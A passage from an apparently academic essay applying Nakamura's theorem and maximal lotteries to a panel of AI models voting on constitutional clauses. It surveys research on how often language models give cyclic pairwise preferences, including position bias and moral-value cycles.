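
| Model | Preference | a over b | b over c | c over a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a over b, b over c, c over a | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | a over b, b over c, c over a | yes | yes | yes |
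| 3 | a, b, c | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | b, c, a | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | c, a, b | yes | no | yes |
| Votes | | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each clause loses to another by four votes to one. If clause a is in force, the panel will vote to replace it with c, then c with b, then b with a, and so on for as long as anyone keeps making proposals. Models 3, 4 and 5 each vote against a different one of these changes.

One cyclic model could not have emptied the core. The core is empty only if at least four models object to each of the three clauses, which takes at least 12 objections. A cyclic model objects to all three clauses and a model with a best clause objects to at most two, so one cyclic model and four others make at most 3 + 8 = 11 objections. Two cyclic models and three others can make at most 6 + 6 = 12, and the profile above has all 12.

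The direction of the cycles matters too. Suppose model 2's cycle is the reverse of model 1's, so that it prefers b to a, c to b and a to c. Models 1 and 2 now object to every clause but never agree on a replacement, so any change needs the votes of all three other models. Emptying the core would take nine objections from models 3, 4 and 5, and they can make only six, so at least one clause is stable whatever rankings those three have.

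This does not help the core without majority dissatisfaction, which counts objections whether or not the objectors agree on a replacement. With the rankings in the table, four models are dissatisfied with each clause, so this stricter core is empty whichever way the two cycles run. The bound on m is still the same for both cores. The proof of sufficiency does not require a coalition's members to agree on a replacement, and the profile used to prove the converse empties the larger core and therefore the smaller one.

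Removing a clause would guarantee a stable choice again, because this rule always has one when there are only two alternatives. Adding a clause can also help. Suppose models 1 and 2 prefer a fourth clause, d, to the other three, while models 3, 4 and 5 put it last. Both cyclic models now have a best alternative, so k falls from two to zero and the rule guarantees a stable clause among four. That clause is d, because only models 3, 4 and 5 would replace it and the rule requires four votes. Clauses a, b and c still lose to one another.

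### Vetoes and unequal quotas

The proof carries over to any simple game. With m ≥ 3 alternatives, the core is certain to be non-empty exactly when any m or fewer winning coalitions share at least one voter who has a best alternative. The guarantee therefore depends on how many voters are cyclic and, except under a quota rule, on which ones.

If a change needs the support of model 1 and at least two of the other four, model 1 has a veto, so ν is infinite. If model 1 has a best clause, that clause is stable however long the agenda is and whatever the others prefer, even if all four are cyclic. If model 1 is the cyclic one, stability is guaranteed only for two alternatives. The coalitions {1, 2, 3} and {1, 4, 5} have only model 1 in common, and for every clause there is another that model 1 prefers. For example, model 1 may prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, while models 2 and 3 rank the clauses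 c, a, b, and models 4 and 5 rank them b, c, a. Models 1, 2 and 3 then replace b with a, models 1, 4 and 5 replace c with b, and all five replace a with c. Giving a veto to the model that seems most capable therefore guarantees stability on longer agendas only if that model has a best clause. Unanimity gives every model a veto and fails only if all of them lack a best clause.

A designer can also vary the quota from clause to clause. Let h(x) be the number of votes needed to bring in alternative x. Ishikawa and Nakamura give a result, which they credit to Polishchuk, that if all voters are acyclic, the core is certain to be non-empty exactly when the sum of n − h(x) over the agenda is less than n. If k voters are cyclic and m is at least 3, the bound on the sum becomes n − k by the same counting.

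In the example with two cyclic models, suppose that bringing in c takes all five votes, while a and b still need four. The sum is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, which is less than 5 − 2 = 3, so a stable clause is again guaranteed. That clause is a, because c can no longer replace it. Requiring unanimity for a instead would make b stable, and requiring it for b would make c stable. Raising one quota restores stability with a smaller change than raising all three, but with voters like these it lets whoever sets the quotas pick the outcome.

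### How often the core would be empty

A panel that has lost the guarantee may still have a stable clause in most of its votes. As a rough illustration, suppose the four-of-five rule applies to three clauses, the cyclic models share one cycle, and each of the other models holds one of the six rankings at random. With two cyclic models, the core is empty only if the other three hold the rankings abc, bca and cab, one each, which happens in 6 of the 216 combinations, or 1 in 36. With three cyclic models, it is empty in 12 of 36 combinations, or 1 in 3. With four, it is always empty, because they can make every change by themselves. These figures are not forecasts, since real models do not draw their rankings at random, but they show how quickly the risk of an empty core grows with the number of cyclic models once the guarantee is lost.

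Theory also gives some reason to expect supermajority cycles to be rare among large numbers of voters with ordinary rankings. Tovey (1997), in *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules*, finds that they become vanishingly rare at any threshold above one half, but "for the disappointing reason that preferences are rare". The group seldom reaches the threshold on any pair, so it has few collective preferences that could form a cycle. Models that share a cycle make the threshold easier to reach, because they vote the same way on every pair in the cycle, while the votes of models with opposite cycles mostly cancel out. The risk to a real panel therefore depends on both how many of its members have cyclic preferences and how often they share a cycle.

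## How choosing by lottery can restore the bound

Models that all prefer a to b, b to c and c to a will vote to replace whichever clause the panel adopts. They may not vote to replace a lottery, in which the panel sets a probability for each clause and then draws one using those probabilities. If each clause has a one-in-three chance, these models will find as much to dislike as to like in any change to the odds.

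A geometric version of Nakamura's theorem shows that some lottery is in the core whenever m is below ν, even if voters have cyclic preferences among the clauses. The theorem on maximal lotteries places no limit on m, but it guarantees only that no other lottery beats the chosen one on average across the voters. A winning coalition may still want to replace the chosen lottery.

### A limit on dimension instead of number

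Some agendas are continuous. For example, a panel might vote on how long a warning should be or how readily a system should refuse. Such an agenda has infinitely many options, so without a veto Nakamura's theorem doesn't guarantee a stable choice, but the geometry of the options can be used instead of their number. Suppose the options form a set that is compact (closed and bounded) and convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its points), and let w be its dimension.

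Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, proved that n voters with continuous and convex preferences always have a stable option exactly when the quota exceeds nw/(w + 1). A preference is convex, roughly, if a voter who likes two options at least as much as x also likes everything between them at least as much. Schofield (1984), in *Social Equilibrium and Cycles on Compact Sets*, extended the guarantee to any rule without a veto, provided that

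w ≤ ν − 2.

Keiding and Peleg (1999), in *Stable Voting Procedures for Committees in Economic Environments*, state that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient, and credit the result to Le Breton. For quota rules the condition is the same as Greenberg's, so his theorem reduces to computing ν, as Freixas and Kurz point out.

Simple majority with five or more voters has a ν of 3, so it is safe only in one dimension, such as when voters choose a point on a single scale. The four-of-five rule is safe in three dimensions.

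The lotteries over a finite agenda form a compact convex set. This set is a line segment for two clauses, a triangle with a clause at each corner for three, and a solid tetrahedron for four. Its dimension is m − 1 because the m probabilities must add up to one. The condition on w therefore becomes m − 1 ≤ ν − 2, which is m < ν again. Greenberg's quota likewise becomes n(m − 1)/m. Greenberg derived the finite theorem from the continuous one.

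### Why some lottery is stable

Keiding and Peleg assume that each voter has a complete and transitive ordering of the options, but the guarantee doesn't require one. It requires continuity, so that a voter who prefers y to x also prefers y to every point close enough to x. It also requires a condition that Schofield (2011), in *Topology and Social Choice*, calls semi-convexity, which means that no point x is a mixture of points the voter prefers to x. *Existence of Equilibrium on a Manifold* (1983) presents this condition as an alternative to acyclicity in proofs that a best choice exists.

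Suppose all voters meet both conditions and w ≤ ν − 2.

1. Suppose some point x is a mixture of points that dominate it. By Carathéodory's theorem, w + 1 of those points are enough to produce x. In a plane, for example, any point inside a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of the corners.
2. Each of these points dominates x through a winning coalition. That makes at most ν − 1 coalitions, so some voter belongs to all of them.
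3. This voter prefers every one of the points to x, yet x is a mixture of them, which semi-convexity forbids. So no point is a mixture of points that dominate it.
4. A theorem that Ky Fan proved in 1961 then gives a point that nothing dominates. Suppose there were none. Continuity and compactness would supply a finite list of points such that at least one of them dominates any given x, along with a continuous map sending each x to a mixture of the listed points that dominate it. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, such a map leaves some point where it is. That point would be a mixture of points that dominate it, contrary to step 3.

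Nakamura's proof assumes that the voter in step 2 has acyclic preferences, while this proof assumes only that the voter never prefers every component of a mixture to the mixture itself.

### Cyclic voters with a best lottery

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed a theory of preference that allows cycles and still meets both conditions. Ordinary utility theory attaches a number to each option. Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear utility attaches a number φ(x, y) to each pair, which measures how strongly the voter prefers x to y. Skew-symmetric means that φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). To compare two lotteries p and q, the voter averages φ over an independent draw from each:

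φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y), summed over all pairs of alternatives x and y.

The voter prefers p to q if the result is positive. Ordinary expected utility is the special case where φ(x, y) is the difference in utility, u(x) − u(y). In general, φ(a, b), φ(b, c) and φ(c, a) can all be positive, so the voter's preferences can form a cycle.

Semi-convexity holds because the score of a mixture of lotteries is an average of their scores. If several lotteries each have a positive score against x, so does any mixture of them. Since x scores zero against itself, it cannot be one of those mixtures. Continuity holds because a small change in the probabilities changes the score only slightly.

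If all the voters have preferences of this kind, lotteries restore the original limit on the number of alternatives, which cyclic voters had reduced to two. For example, the four-of-five rule is again safe with four clauses.

Lotteries also give each cyclic voter a best alternative, which it lacked among the clauses. Suppose a model prefers a to b with strength α, b to c with strength β, and c to a with strength γ. Its only best lottery over the three gives a, b and c chances in the proportion β : γ : α. Because there are infinitely many lotteries, the fact that each voter has a best one guarantees a stable outcome only under a rule with a veto. Under other rules, the guarantee also depends on convexity.

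The five voters in the earlier example, two of them cyclic, had no stable clause under the four-of-five rule. Suppose models 1 and 2 hold all three preferences in their cycle equally strongly. Against an equal lottery over a, b and c, clause a gains as much from the chance of b as it loses from the chance of c, so it scores zero. The same is true of b and c, and therefore of every lottery over the three clauses. Models 1 and 2 therefore prefer no alternative to the equal lottery. Only the other three voters could support a change, which is one vote short of the quota, so the equal lottery is in the core.

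Which lottery is stable depends on how strongly each model prefers one clause to another. Suppose models 1 and 2 care three times as much about a over b as about the other two pairs, while the rest care equally about every pair. Models 1, 2, 3 and 5 would all replace the equal lottery with one that has chances of 1/2 for a, 1/10 for b and 2/5 for c. The core still contains a lottery, as the theorem requires, such as 1/5 for a, 1/5 for b and 3/5 for c, which models 1 and 2 both consider best. A panel that records only which clause each model prefers would not have enough information to find such a lottery.

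### Lotteries that unite the objectors

Once m reaches ν, lotteries no longer guarantee stability and can even remove it. Suppose five models vote on five clauses by the four-of-five rule, and each wants a different clause and is indifferent among the rest. Without lotteries, every clause is stable, because the four models that object to it all want different replacements. If lotteries are allowed, any lottery gives some clause a positive chance. The four models that favour the other clauses would all gain if the panel divided that chance equally among their favourites. Their four votes are enough to make the change, so no lottery is stable and the core is empty.

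The same argument works for any rule with m ≥ ν, using the coalitions from the earlier construction of the paradox. If each voter's favourite depends on the first coalition that excludes that voter, every lottery loses to another. So for voters of Fishburn's kind, m < ν is the exact limit. One objection to the core without majority dissatisfaction is that it lets a coalition reject a clause without agreeing on a replacement. The example also weakens this objection, because if lotteries are available and the objectors care enough about their own favourites, they may be able to agree on a lottery over those favourites.

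### Maximal lotteries

The majority margin of clause x over clause y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q, the expected margin of a clause drawn from p over a clause drawn from q is at least zero.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, describe a maximal lottery as the equilibrium of a game. Two players each name a clause, and the player whose clause more voters prefer collects the majority margin from the other. Because the game treats both players alike, the minimax theorem guarantees each a way of randomising that never loses on average, whatever the other does. This mixed strategy is the maximal lottery. The argument holds however the margins arose, so it covers any number of clauses and any mixture of cyclic and acyclic voters. A computer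 can find the lottery by linear programming.

Suppose a beats b by 3 votes, b beats c by 1, and c beats a by 2. With five models this can happen if the votes are four to one, three to two, and three to one with one model undecided. Let x, y and z be the chances of a, b and c. The lottery must not lose on average to any single clause:

- against a, 2z − 3y ≥ 0
- against b, 3x − z ≥ 0
- against c, y − 2x ≥ 0

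Together these give 2z ≥ 3y ≥ 6x ≥ 2z, so all three hold with equality. The only solution is x = 1/6, y = 2/6 and z = 3/6.

Each clause's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two, so extra support for a over b oddly lowers a's chance and raises c's. If a's lead over b grows from 3 to 5, the chances of a, b and c change from 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 to 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8.

A maximal lottery need not be in the core. Suppose three models vote by simple majority and rank three clauses a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. Every pairwise margin is 1, so the maximal lottery gives each clause a chance of 1/3. Suppose each model prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give it the better clause. Models 1 and 2 would then prefer a lottery with chances of 1/3 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/6 for c. Model 3 loses twice as much from the change as either of them gains, so the expected margin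 is zero and the equal lottery is still maximal, even though two of the three models would vote to replace it.

The geometric proof fails here at step 2. Models 2 and 3 would accept the chances 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, while models 1 and 3 would accept 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. The average of the three replacements is the equal lottery. Step 2 requires one model to belong to all three pairs, and none does, because ν is only 3.

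In a 2020 paper, Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt connected Fishburn's preferences with maximal lotteries. Kenneth Arrow had shown that no reasonable way of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of conditions, including respect for unanimous preferences and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Brandl and Brandt let both the voters and the group have continuous, convex preferences over lotteries, which need not be transitive. If the method must also treat voters equally, it can meet the conditions only if each voter prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give it the better outcome, so φ is always 1, 0 or −1. The group's φ is the sum of the voters', which is the table of margins, and its best choices are the maximal lotteries, so for these voters the panel needs only the pairwise ballots.

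### Lotteries in the training of language models

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose maximal lotteries as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to fit a language model to people's wishes. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from these comparisons to give each response a single score, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

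Their main example has five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the others by three votes to two. But red wins more comparisons in total, 7 against 6 for blue and 2 for green, and RLHF in effect counts these wins, so it favours red. Without green on the list, RLHF would favour blue. The maximal lottery picks blue with certainty, with or without green. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, approximates maximal lotteries. It trains a model to give responses that people would prefer to those of a rival model. In controlled experiments, it followed majorities and dealt with cycles better than standard RLHF.

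How often this matters depends on how common cycles are. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent a group's preferences if and only if the majority preference has no cycle. They also show that if at least three people draw their rankings at random from a broad family of distributions, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. The Nash solution mixes several responses if and only if no response beats all the others. With three people, the chance that some response beats all the others falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses.

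Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF is less worrying in practice because usually only one person labels each pair of responses. If every pair has exactly one label, the reward model gives its highest score to any response that wins all its comparisons, even if there are cycles among the other responses. If three responses form a cycle and no other response beats any of them, the three get equal scores. RLHF can therefore find a best response when one exists, so the argument for lotteries depends on cycles that leave no best response.

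Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, build both possibilities into the preference model. Their score for one response over another is the difference between two rewards plus a skew-symmetric bilinear term. This term has the same algebraic form as Fishburn's but applies to learned vectors instead of probabilities. The margins in the worked example can be split in the same way. Rewards of 1/3 for a, 1/3 for c and −2/3 for b give a and c each a lead of 1 over b. The remainder is a pure cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 2.

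Huang and colleagues also prove that an earlier model, which had only the bilinear term, cannot always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. The combined model can represent it because it has a separate reward. Kumabe and Mihara's theorem covers this pattern, a best alternative with a cycle below it. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the combined model improved on the baselines by 1.23 per cent with the small model Gemma-2B-it. This modest gain may mean that cycles matter little on that benchmark, or that the combined model captures few of them.

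All four papers aim to model human preferences, not those of language models. Liu and colleagues give each person a full ranking, so cycles arise only when the rankings are combined, whereas Xiao and colleagues allow an individual labeller to have cyclic preferences. The mathematics would apply equally to a panel of language models, but the experiments don't show whether such a panel would accept a lottery over clauses.

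### Objections to governing by lottery

Suppose five models share the cycle, hold the equal lottery, and draw clause a. All five prefer c to a, so they will replace a with c if the rules allow another vote. The lottery was stable only until the draw. The panel could ban further votes for a year, but a ban would protect any clause, however the panel chose it. The lottery adds only that no winning coalition would have preferred different odds at the start of the year.

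Alternatively, the panel could adopt the lottery itself as the policy, with a fresh draw for every doubtful request. Models trained towards a Nash equilibrium already work somewhat like this, since they learn a distribution over responses. The panel would then have no reason to reopen the vote after any particular draw. But users with identical requests would get different treatment, and a determined user could keep asking. If each clause has a one-in-three chance, someone who asks five times has an 87 per cent chance of getting help at least once. For a clause meant to prevent misuse, that seems to me a worse defect than instability.

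A constitution that owes its content to chance may also lack authority. But a maximal lottery leaves nothing to chance if one clause beats all the others, because that clause gets a probability of one. When no clause does, other procedures are partly arbitrary too, since their outcome can depend on the order of proposals or favor the clause already in force, and a lottery at least makes the odds public. Maura-Rivero and colleagues make a similar point about RLHF, where random variation in training can decide between equally good options. However, maximal lotteries ignore the quota. A clause that beats every rival by three votes to two is certain to win, even if the designers required four votes to stop narrow majorities from changing the constitution. To keep that protection, a designer needs a lottery from the core instead.

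The geometric guarantee also depends on the models' preferences over lotteries, which can't be inferred from their choices between clauses. A model might reasonably want a predictable rule, and so prefer any one of a, b and c for certain to an equal chance of the three. That breaks semi-convexity, because the equal lottery is a mixture of three things the model prefers to it. If all five models shared the cycle and preferred the certainty of some clause to every genuine lottery, the core would be empty even under unanimity. *Existence of Equilibrium on a Manifold* concedes that convexity, like acyclicity, may well fail in political and economic situations.

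Researchers could test for this with the forced choices they already use, by asking a model to choose between the equal lottery and each clause, presenting each pair in both orders. Fishburn's theory implies that the three scores add up to zero, so the model cannot prefer all three clauses to the lottery, or the lottery to all three clauses. Only a preference for all three clauses over the lottery would threaten the guarantee, since the opposite preference is compatible with semi-convexity. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about lotteries and found that larger models valued them at close to the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because they fitted a single utility to each outcome, which rules out cycles among the outcomes.

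## How often language models give cyclic answers

How much of Nakamura's guarantee still holds depends on how many voters have no best alternative. Experiments on language models usually measure the cycle rate instead, which is the share of triples of items on which a model's pairwise choices form a cycle. A model that chose at random would have a cycle rate of 25 per cent, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices within a triple are cycles. Most models have much lower rates, and the lowest are below 1 per cent. But a model with a low cycle rate on varied items may still have no best alternative on a shortlist of similar clauses.

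### Models that judge chatbot answers

Much of the evidence comes from research on language models as judges, in which one model compares the answers of others. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two judges that are now several generations old, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judges compared answers within four trios of chatbots, some close in quality and others far apart, on each of the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard collection of test prompts. The researchers showed each pair of answers twice in each order and averaged the probability that the judge gave to each answer.

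GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0 to 8.5 per cent of instructions, depending on the trio, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 20.9 to 22.9 per cent. Most of these cases are not cycles. Xu and colleagues treated any probability between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent as a tie, and they counted many patterns that include ties as violations, although these are acyclic and Nakamura's theorem covers them. They also published results without the tie band, which leaves only cycles:

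| Trio of chatbots | GPT-4-Turbo, ties included | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, ties included | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Best far ahead, other two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Worst far behind, other two close | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo gave few cyclic answers even though it was a poor judge. On more than 96 per cent of instructions, swapping the order of the answers reversed its preference on at least one pair. Averaging over the two orders left many of its preferences close to fifty-fifty. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as favouring longer answers, determined the preferences that remained. A judge that always prefers the longer answer ranks answers consistently, so it satisfies Nakamura's assumption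 even if its judgement is poor.

Xu and colleagues also compared 20 chatbots by averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, and found no cycles in these averages. When they used only one reply per comparison, with the answers in random order, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. A panel could average similarly by having each model compare two clauses on many sample requests before voting. This would reduce the effect of chance, but averages can also create cycles, as Condorcet's paradox shows.

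Newer judges still give some cyclic answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which introduces a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, reports cycles in 4.7 per cent of the triples it counts for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. It leaves out triples in which the first two comparisons have the same winner, because the third comparison could not then complete a cycle. The rates would therefore be lower as shares of all triples.

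*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that research on LLM judges has found intransitivity to be common, to vary between models and tasks, and to be worse in weaker judges. The link with weaker judges is less certain for cycles than for intransitivity in general. GPT-3.5-Turbo had fewer cycles than GPT-4-Turbo on two of the four trios, and Gemini-2.5 had over three times the violation rate of the older GPT-4o.

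### Do more capable models have fewer cycles?

Mazeika and colleagues measured 23 models' own preferences among 500 possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. After pooling answers from both orders of presenting the options, they drew random triples of outcomes and calculated the probability that the preferences formed a cycle. This probability fell steeply as scores rose on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and was below 1 per cent for the largest models of early 2025.

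Wang and colleagues found a similar trend in 2026 when models had to carry out the tasks they chose. Their 20 models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study used 20 groups of ten questions, most of them from Quora, and 20 groups of nine work tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark. Each model compared every pair within a group, with the two options in random order. This gave 900 pairs and 2,400 triples of questions, and 720 pairs and 1,680 triples of tasks, per model.

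On the questions, the correlation between a model's capability and the logarithm of its cycle rate was −0.67, with capability measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Six other measures of capability gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82. Wang and colleagues plot each model's cycle rate but do not list the values.

Part of the trend comes from position bias. Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest bias, favouring the first of two work tasks by odds of 257 to 1. When Wang and colleagues excluded models that favoured one position by about three to one or more, the correlation on the questions weakened to −0.60 among the remaining 14 models, and the rank correlation, at −0.43, was no longer statistically significant. On the work tasks, 13 models remained and the correlation was only −0.25, also not significant. There is therefore reasonable evidence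 that more capable models are less cyclic in choosing questions for reasons other than position bias, but little evidence of this for work tasks.

Wang and colleagues consider the results for all 20 models more representative, because a model with cyclic choices is incoherent whether or not position bias is the cause. For a vote on clauses, the relevant figure depends on how the panel asks about each pair. A panel that asks once will get the cycles that position bias causes. If it asks in both orders and pools the answers, it will avoid many of them, and the results without the strongly biased models are a better guide.

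### How position bias produces cycles

The number of cycles that position bias produces depends on which option the experimenter lists first in each pair, as in the earlier example of a model that always picks the first option.

| How the experimenter shows the pairs | Result for clauses a, b and c |
|---|---|
| a before b, b before c, c before a | always a cycle |
| Each pair in random order | a cycle one time in four |
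| Always in alphabetical order | always the ranking a, b, c |
| Both orders, with the answers pooled | every pair undecided |

The same model can therefore have a cycle rate of 100, 25 or 0 per cent. An experiment that always lists the options in the same order could find no cycles in a model that ignores their content.

Reusing one correction for position bias across tasks would be risky, because the bias changes with the task. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second option when choosing questions and the first when choosing work tasks. DeepSeek V3 strongly favoured the second option when choosing questions but had almost no bias when choosing work tasks. Models that reasoned before answering were less biased on average. The bias is measured in Elo points, with 400 points corresponding to odds of ten to one. On work tasks, it averaged 101 points for models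 that could reason and 417 for the others.

Reducing position bias doesn't always reduce cycles, however. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write out its reasoning before comparing answers from the three similar chatbots. The order of the answers then never changed its preference on 301 instructions, up from 217, but the number of instructions with cycles also rose, from 23 to 47. They suggest that reasoning brings out the judge's own criteria, which may conflict when the answers are close. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria without asking it to reason made almost no difference, and the number of instructions with cycles stayed at 23.

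### Improving one option step by step

A model can have a low cycle rate and still do badly on other tests of coherence. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether making an option better also makes a model more likely to choose it. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set, giving each outcome a "ladder" of seven versions. After checking the ladders with GPT-5.5, they kept 100.

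They then compared every version with the same 30 statements about other matters, asking about each pair ten times in each order. Against any one statement, a better version should win at least as often as a worse one. The seven win rates on a ladder form a curve, and each model produced 3,000 of these, one for every combination of ladder and statement. The main result is the percentage of curves that never fell:

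| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Even the best model had a reversal in about a fifth of its curves. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, both with and without reasoning, so Ajayi and colleagues reject the conclusion that models become coherent as they get larger. Reasoning helped five of these six models, especially the GPT models.

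The models could tell better versions of an outcome from worse ones. GPT-5.4 with reasoning chose the better version in 99.4 per cent of direct comparisons. Curves without reversals accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in win rates on average, so the win rates mostly moved in one direction. The failures came from smaller inconsistencies when the models compared the versions with outside statements.

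These results are compatible with cycle rates below 1 per cent, partly because most kinds of reversal are not cycles. A reversal produces a cycle only if the win rate drops from above one half to below it. Ajayi and colleagues give the example of a curve that fails because the fourth version of an outcome beats an outside statement 50 per cent of the time and the fifth only 48. With a cut-off of one half, the model prefers the fifth version to the fourth and the statement to the fifth, but is undecided between the fourth and the statement, so its preferences are intransitive but acyclic. A fall from 95 to 90 per cent would also count as a failure, but it would not produce a cycle because the model prefers both versions to the statement.

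Even a reversal that produces a cycle has little effect on the cycle rate. Suppose a model always prefers better versions to worse ones, and prefers versions 4, 6 and 7 to an outside statement, s, but prefers s to versions 1, 2, 3 and 5. It then prefers version 5 to version 4, version 4 to s, and s to version 5. This is the only cycle among the 56 triples that the eight items can form, so the cycle rate is 1.8 per cent. GPT-5.4 with reasoning failed on 41.4 per cent of its curves. If every failure contained one cycle like this, its cycle rate on these items would be only 0.7 per cent.

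The model in this example also has a best alternative, because it prefers version 7 to everything else. Kumabe and Mihara's theorem therefore covers it, even though it fails Ajayi and colleagues' test. The theorem would also cover a model that consistently preferred worse outcomes to better ones. Such a model would have no cycles but would fail on nearly every curve. Ajayi and colleagues report that GLM-4.5 Base, which lacks the usual training as an assistant, showed a strong trend in the wrong direction, and that only 10.1 per cent of its curves never fell.

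The choice of items also affects how often models give cyclic answers. Random triples from 500 varied outcomes mostly contain items that are easy to tell apart, whereas neighbouring versions on a ladder are almost the same. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that models may be unable to distinguish some of these versions.

Coherence also seemed to depend on the topic. Among models with reasoning, 89 per cent of curves about life and species never fell, compared with 43 per cent for religion and 39 per cent for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. If so, a panel voting on contested clauses would probably be less coherent than the averages. But the evidence is limited, because only one ladder was about religion and only three were about personal freedom.

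### Cycles among moral values

Clauses in a constitution often set one value against another, so cycles among values would be especially relevant. In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 3,302 moral dilemmas, each with five steps of increasing severity. At each step, the model chose between two actions that expressed different values, such as care and fairness. Three language models had labelled the actions with these values beforehand, and people settled cases where all three disagreed. Wu and colleagues then calculated how often each value was chosen over each of the others.

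They describe the results for care, sanctity and fairness as a locally non-transitive cycle:

| Comparison | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | GLM-4-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care over sanctity | 59% | 61% | 66% |
| Sanctity over fairness | 57% | 56% | 58% |
| Care over fairness | 52% | 53% | 54% |

But care still beats fairness in all three models, so with a cut-off of one half, each ranks care first, sanctity second and fairness third. With a cut-off of 55 per cent, neither care nor fairness beats the other. The preference is then intransitive but still acyclic, and care is still the best alternative. The figures do violate strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition that the theorem does not require. Under this condition, DeepSeek-V3 would have to choose care over fairness at least 59 per cent of the time, the larger of its other two win rates.

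The win rates also come from different dilemmas. A model might choose care over fairness when a life is in danger and fairness over care when the harm is slight. Its average win rates therefore depend on the mix of dilemmas as well as on its priorities.

Wasson and colleagues provide better evidence of real cycles. The seven moral principles in their questions form 35 triples. For the three groups with the most severe violations, each shown in both orders, Llama 4's choices fitted a single ranking in only one of six sets. Each of the five failures came from one or two triples, and the triple of fairness, authority and one form of care appeared in three of the five. Random mistakes would be unlikely to fall on the same triple so often. Chawla and colleagues suggest that systematic cycles may arise because a model's answers mix several orderings, each consistent on its own.

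As with the ladders, a few cyclic triples can make a demanding test fail. One or two cyclic triples out of 35 is a cycle rate of 3 to 6 per cent, but even one rules out a single ranking of all seven principles. A cyclic triple rules out a best alternative only if its three principles are at the top.

### From cycle rates to best alternatives

When choices are forced, a model's cycle rate sets a simple limit on how often it can lack a best alternative. Suppose a model strictly prefers one clause in every pair, and no clause is best.

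1. Take a clause x that wins at least as many comparisons as any other. Since x is not best, the model prefers some clause y to it.
2. If y also beat every clause that x beats, y would have more wins than x. So x must beat some clause z that beats y.
3. The model therefore prefers y to x, x to z, and z to y, which is a cycle of three.

A model without a best alternative thus has at least one cyclic triple. If the cycle rate on agendas of this kind is c, the average number of cyclic triples per agenda is c times the number of triples. The chance of having at least one cannot exceed that average, so

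chance of no best alternative ≤ c × m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6.

For comparison, if a model chooses at random between each pair of m clauses, the probability that one clause beats all the others is m/2^(m−1). Each clause has a 1 in 2^(m−1) chance of winning all its m − 1 comparisons, and at most one clause can do so, so the m probabilities add.

| Clauses (m) | Triples | Limit at a cycle rate of 1% | Limit at a cycle rate of 5% | Chance of no best clause with random answers |
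|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 4% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 10% | 50% | 69% |
| 10 | 120 | none | none | 98% |

With three clauses, the chance of having no best alternative equals the cycle rate. With four clauses and a cycle rate of 1 per cent, at least 96 per cent of agendas have a best alternative. With ten clauses and the same cycle rate, the formula's upper bound on the chance of having no best alternative is 120 per cent, so the cycle rate alone puts no useful limit on that chance.

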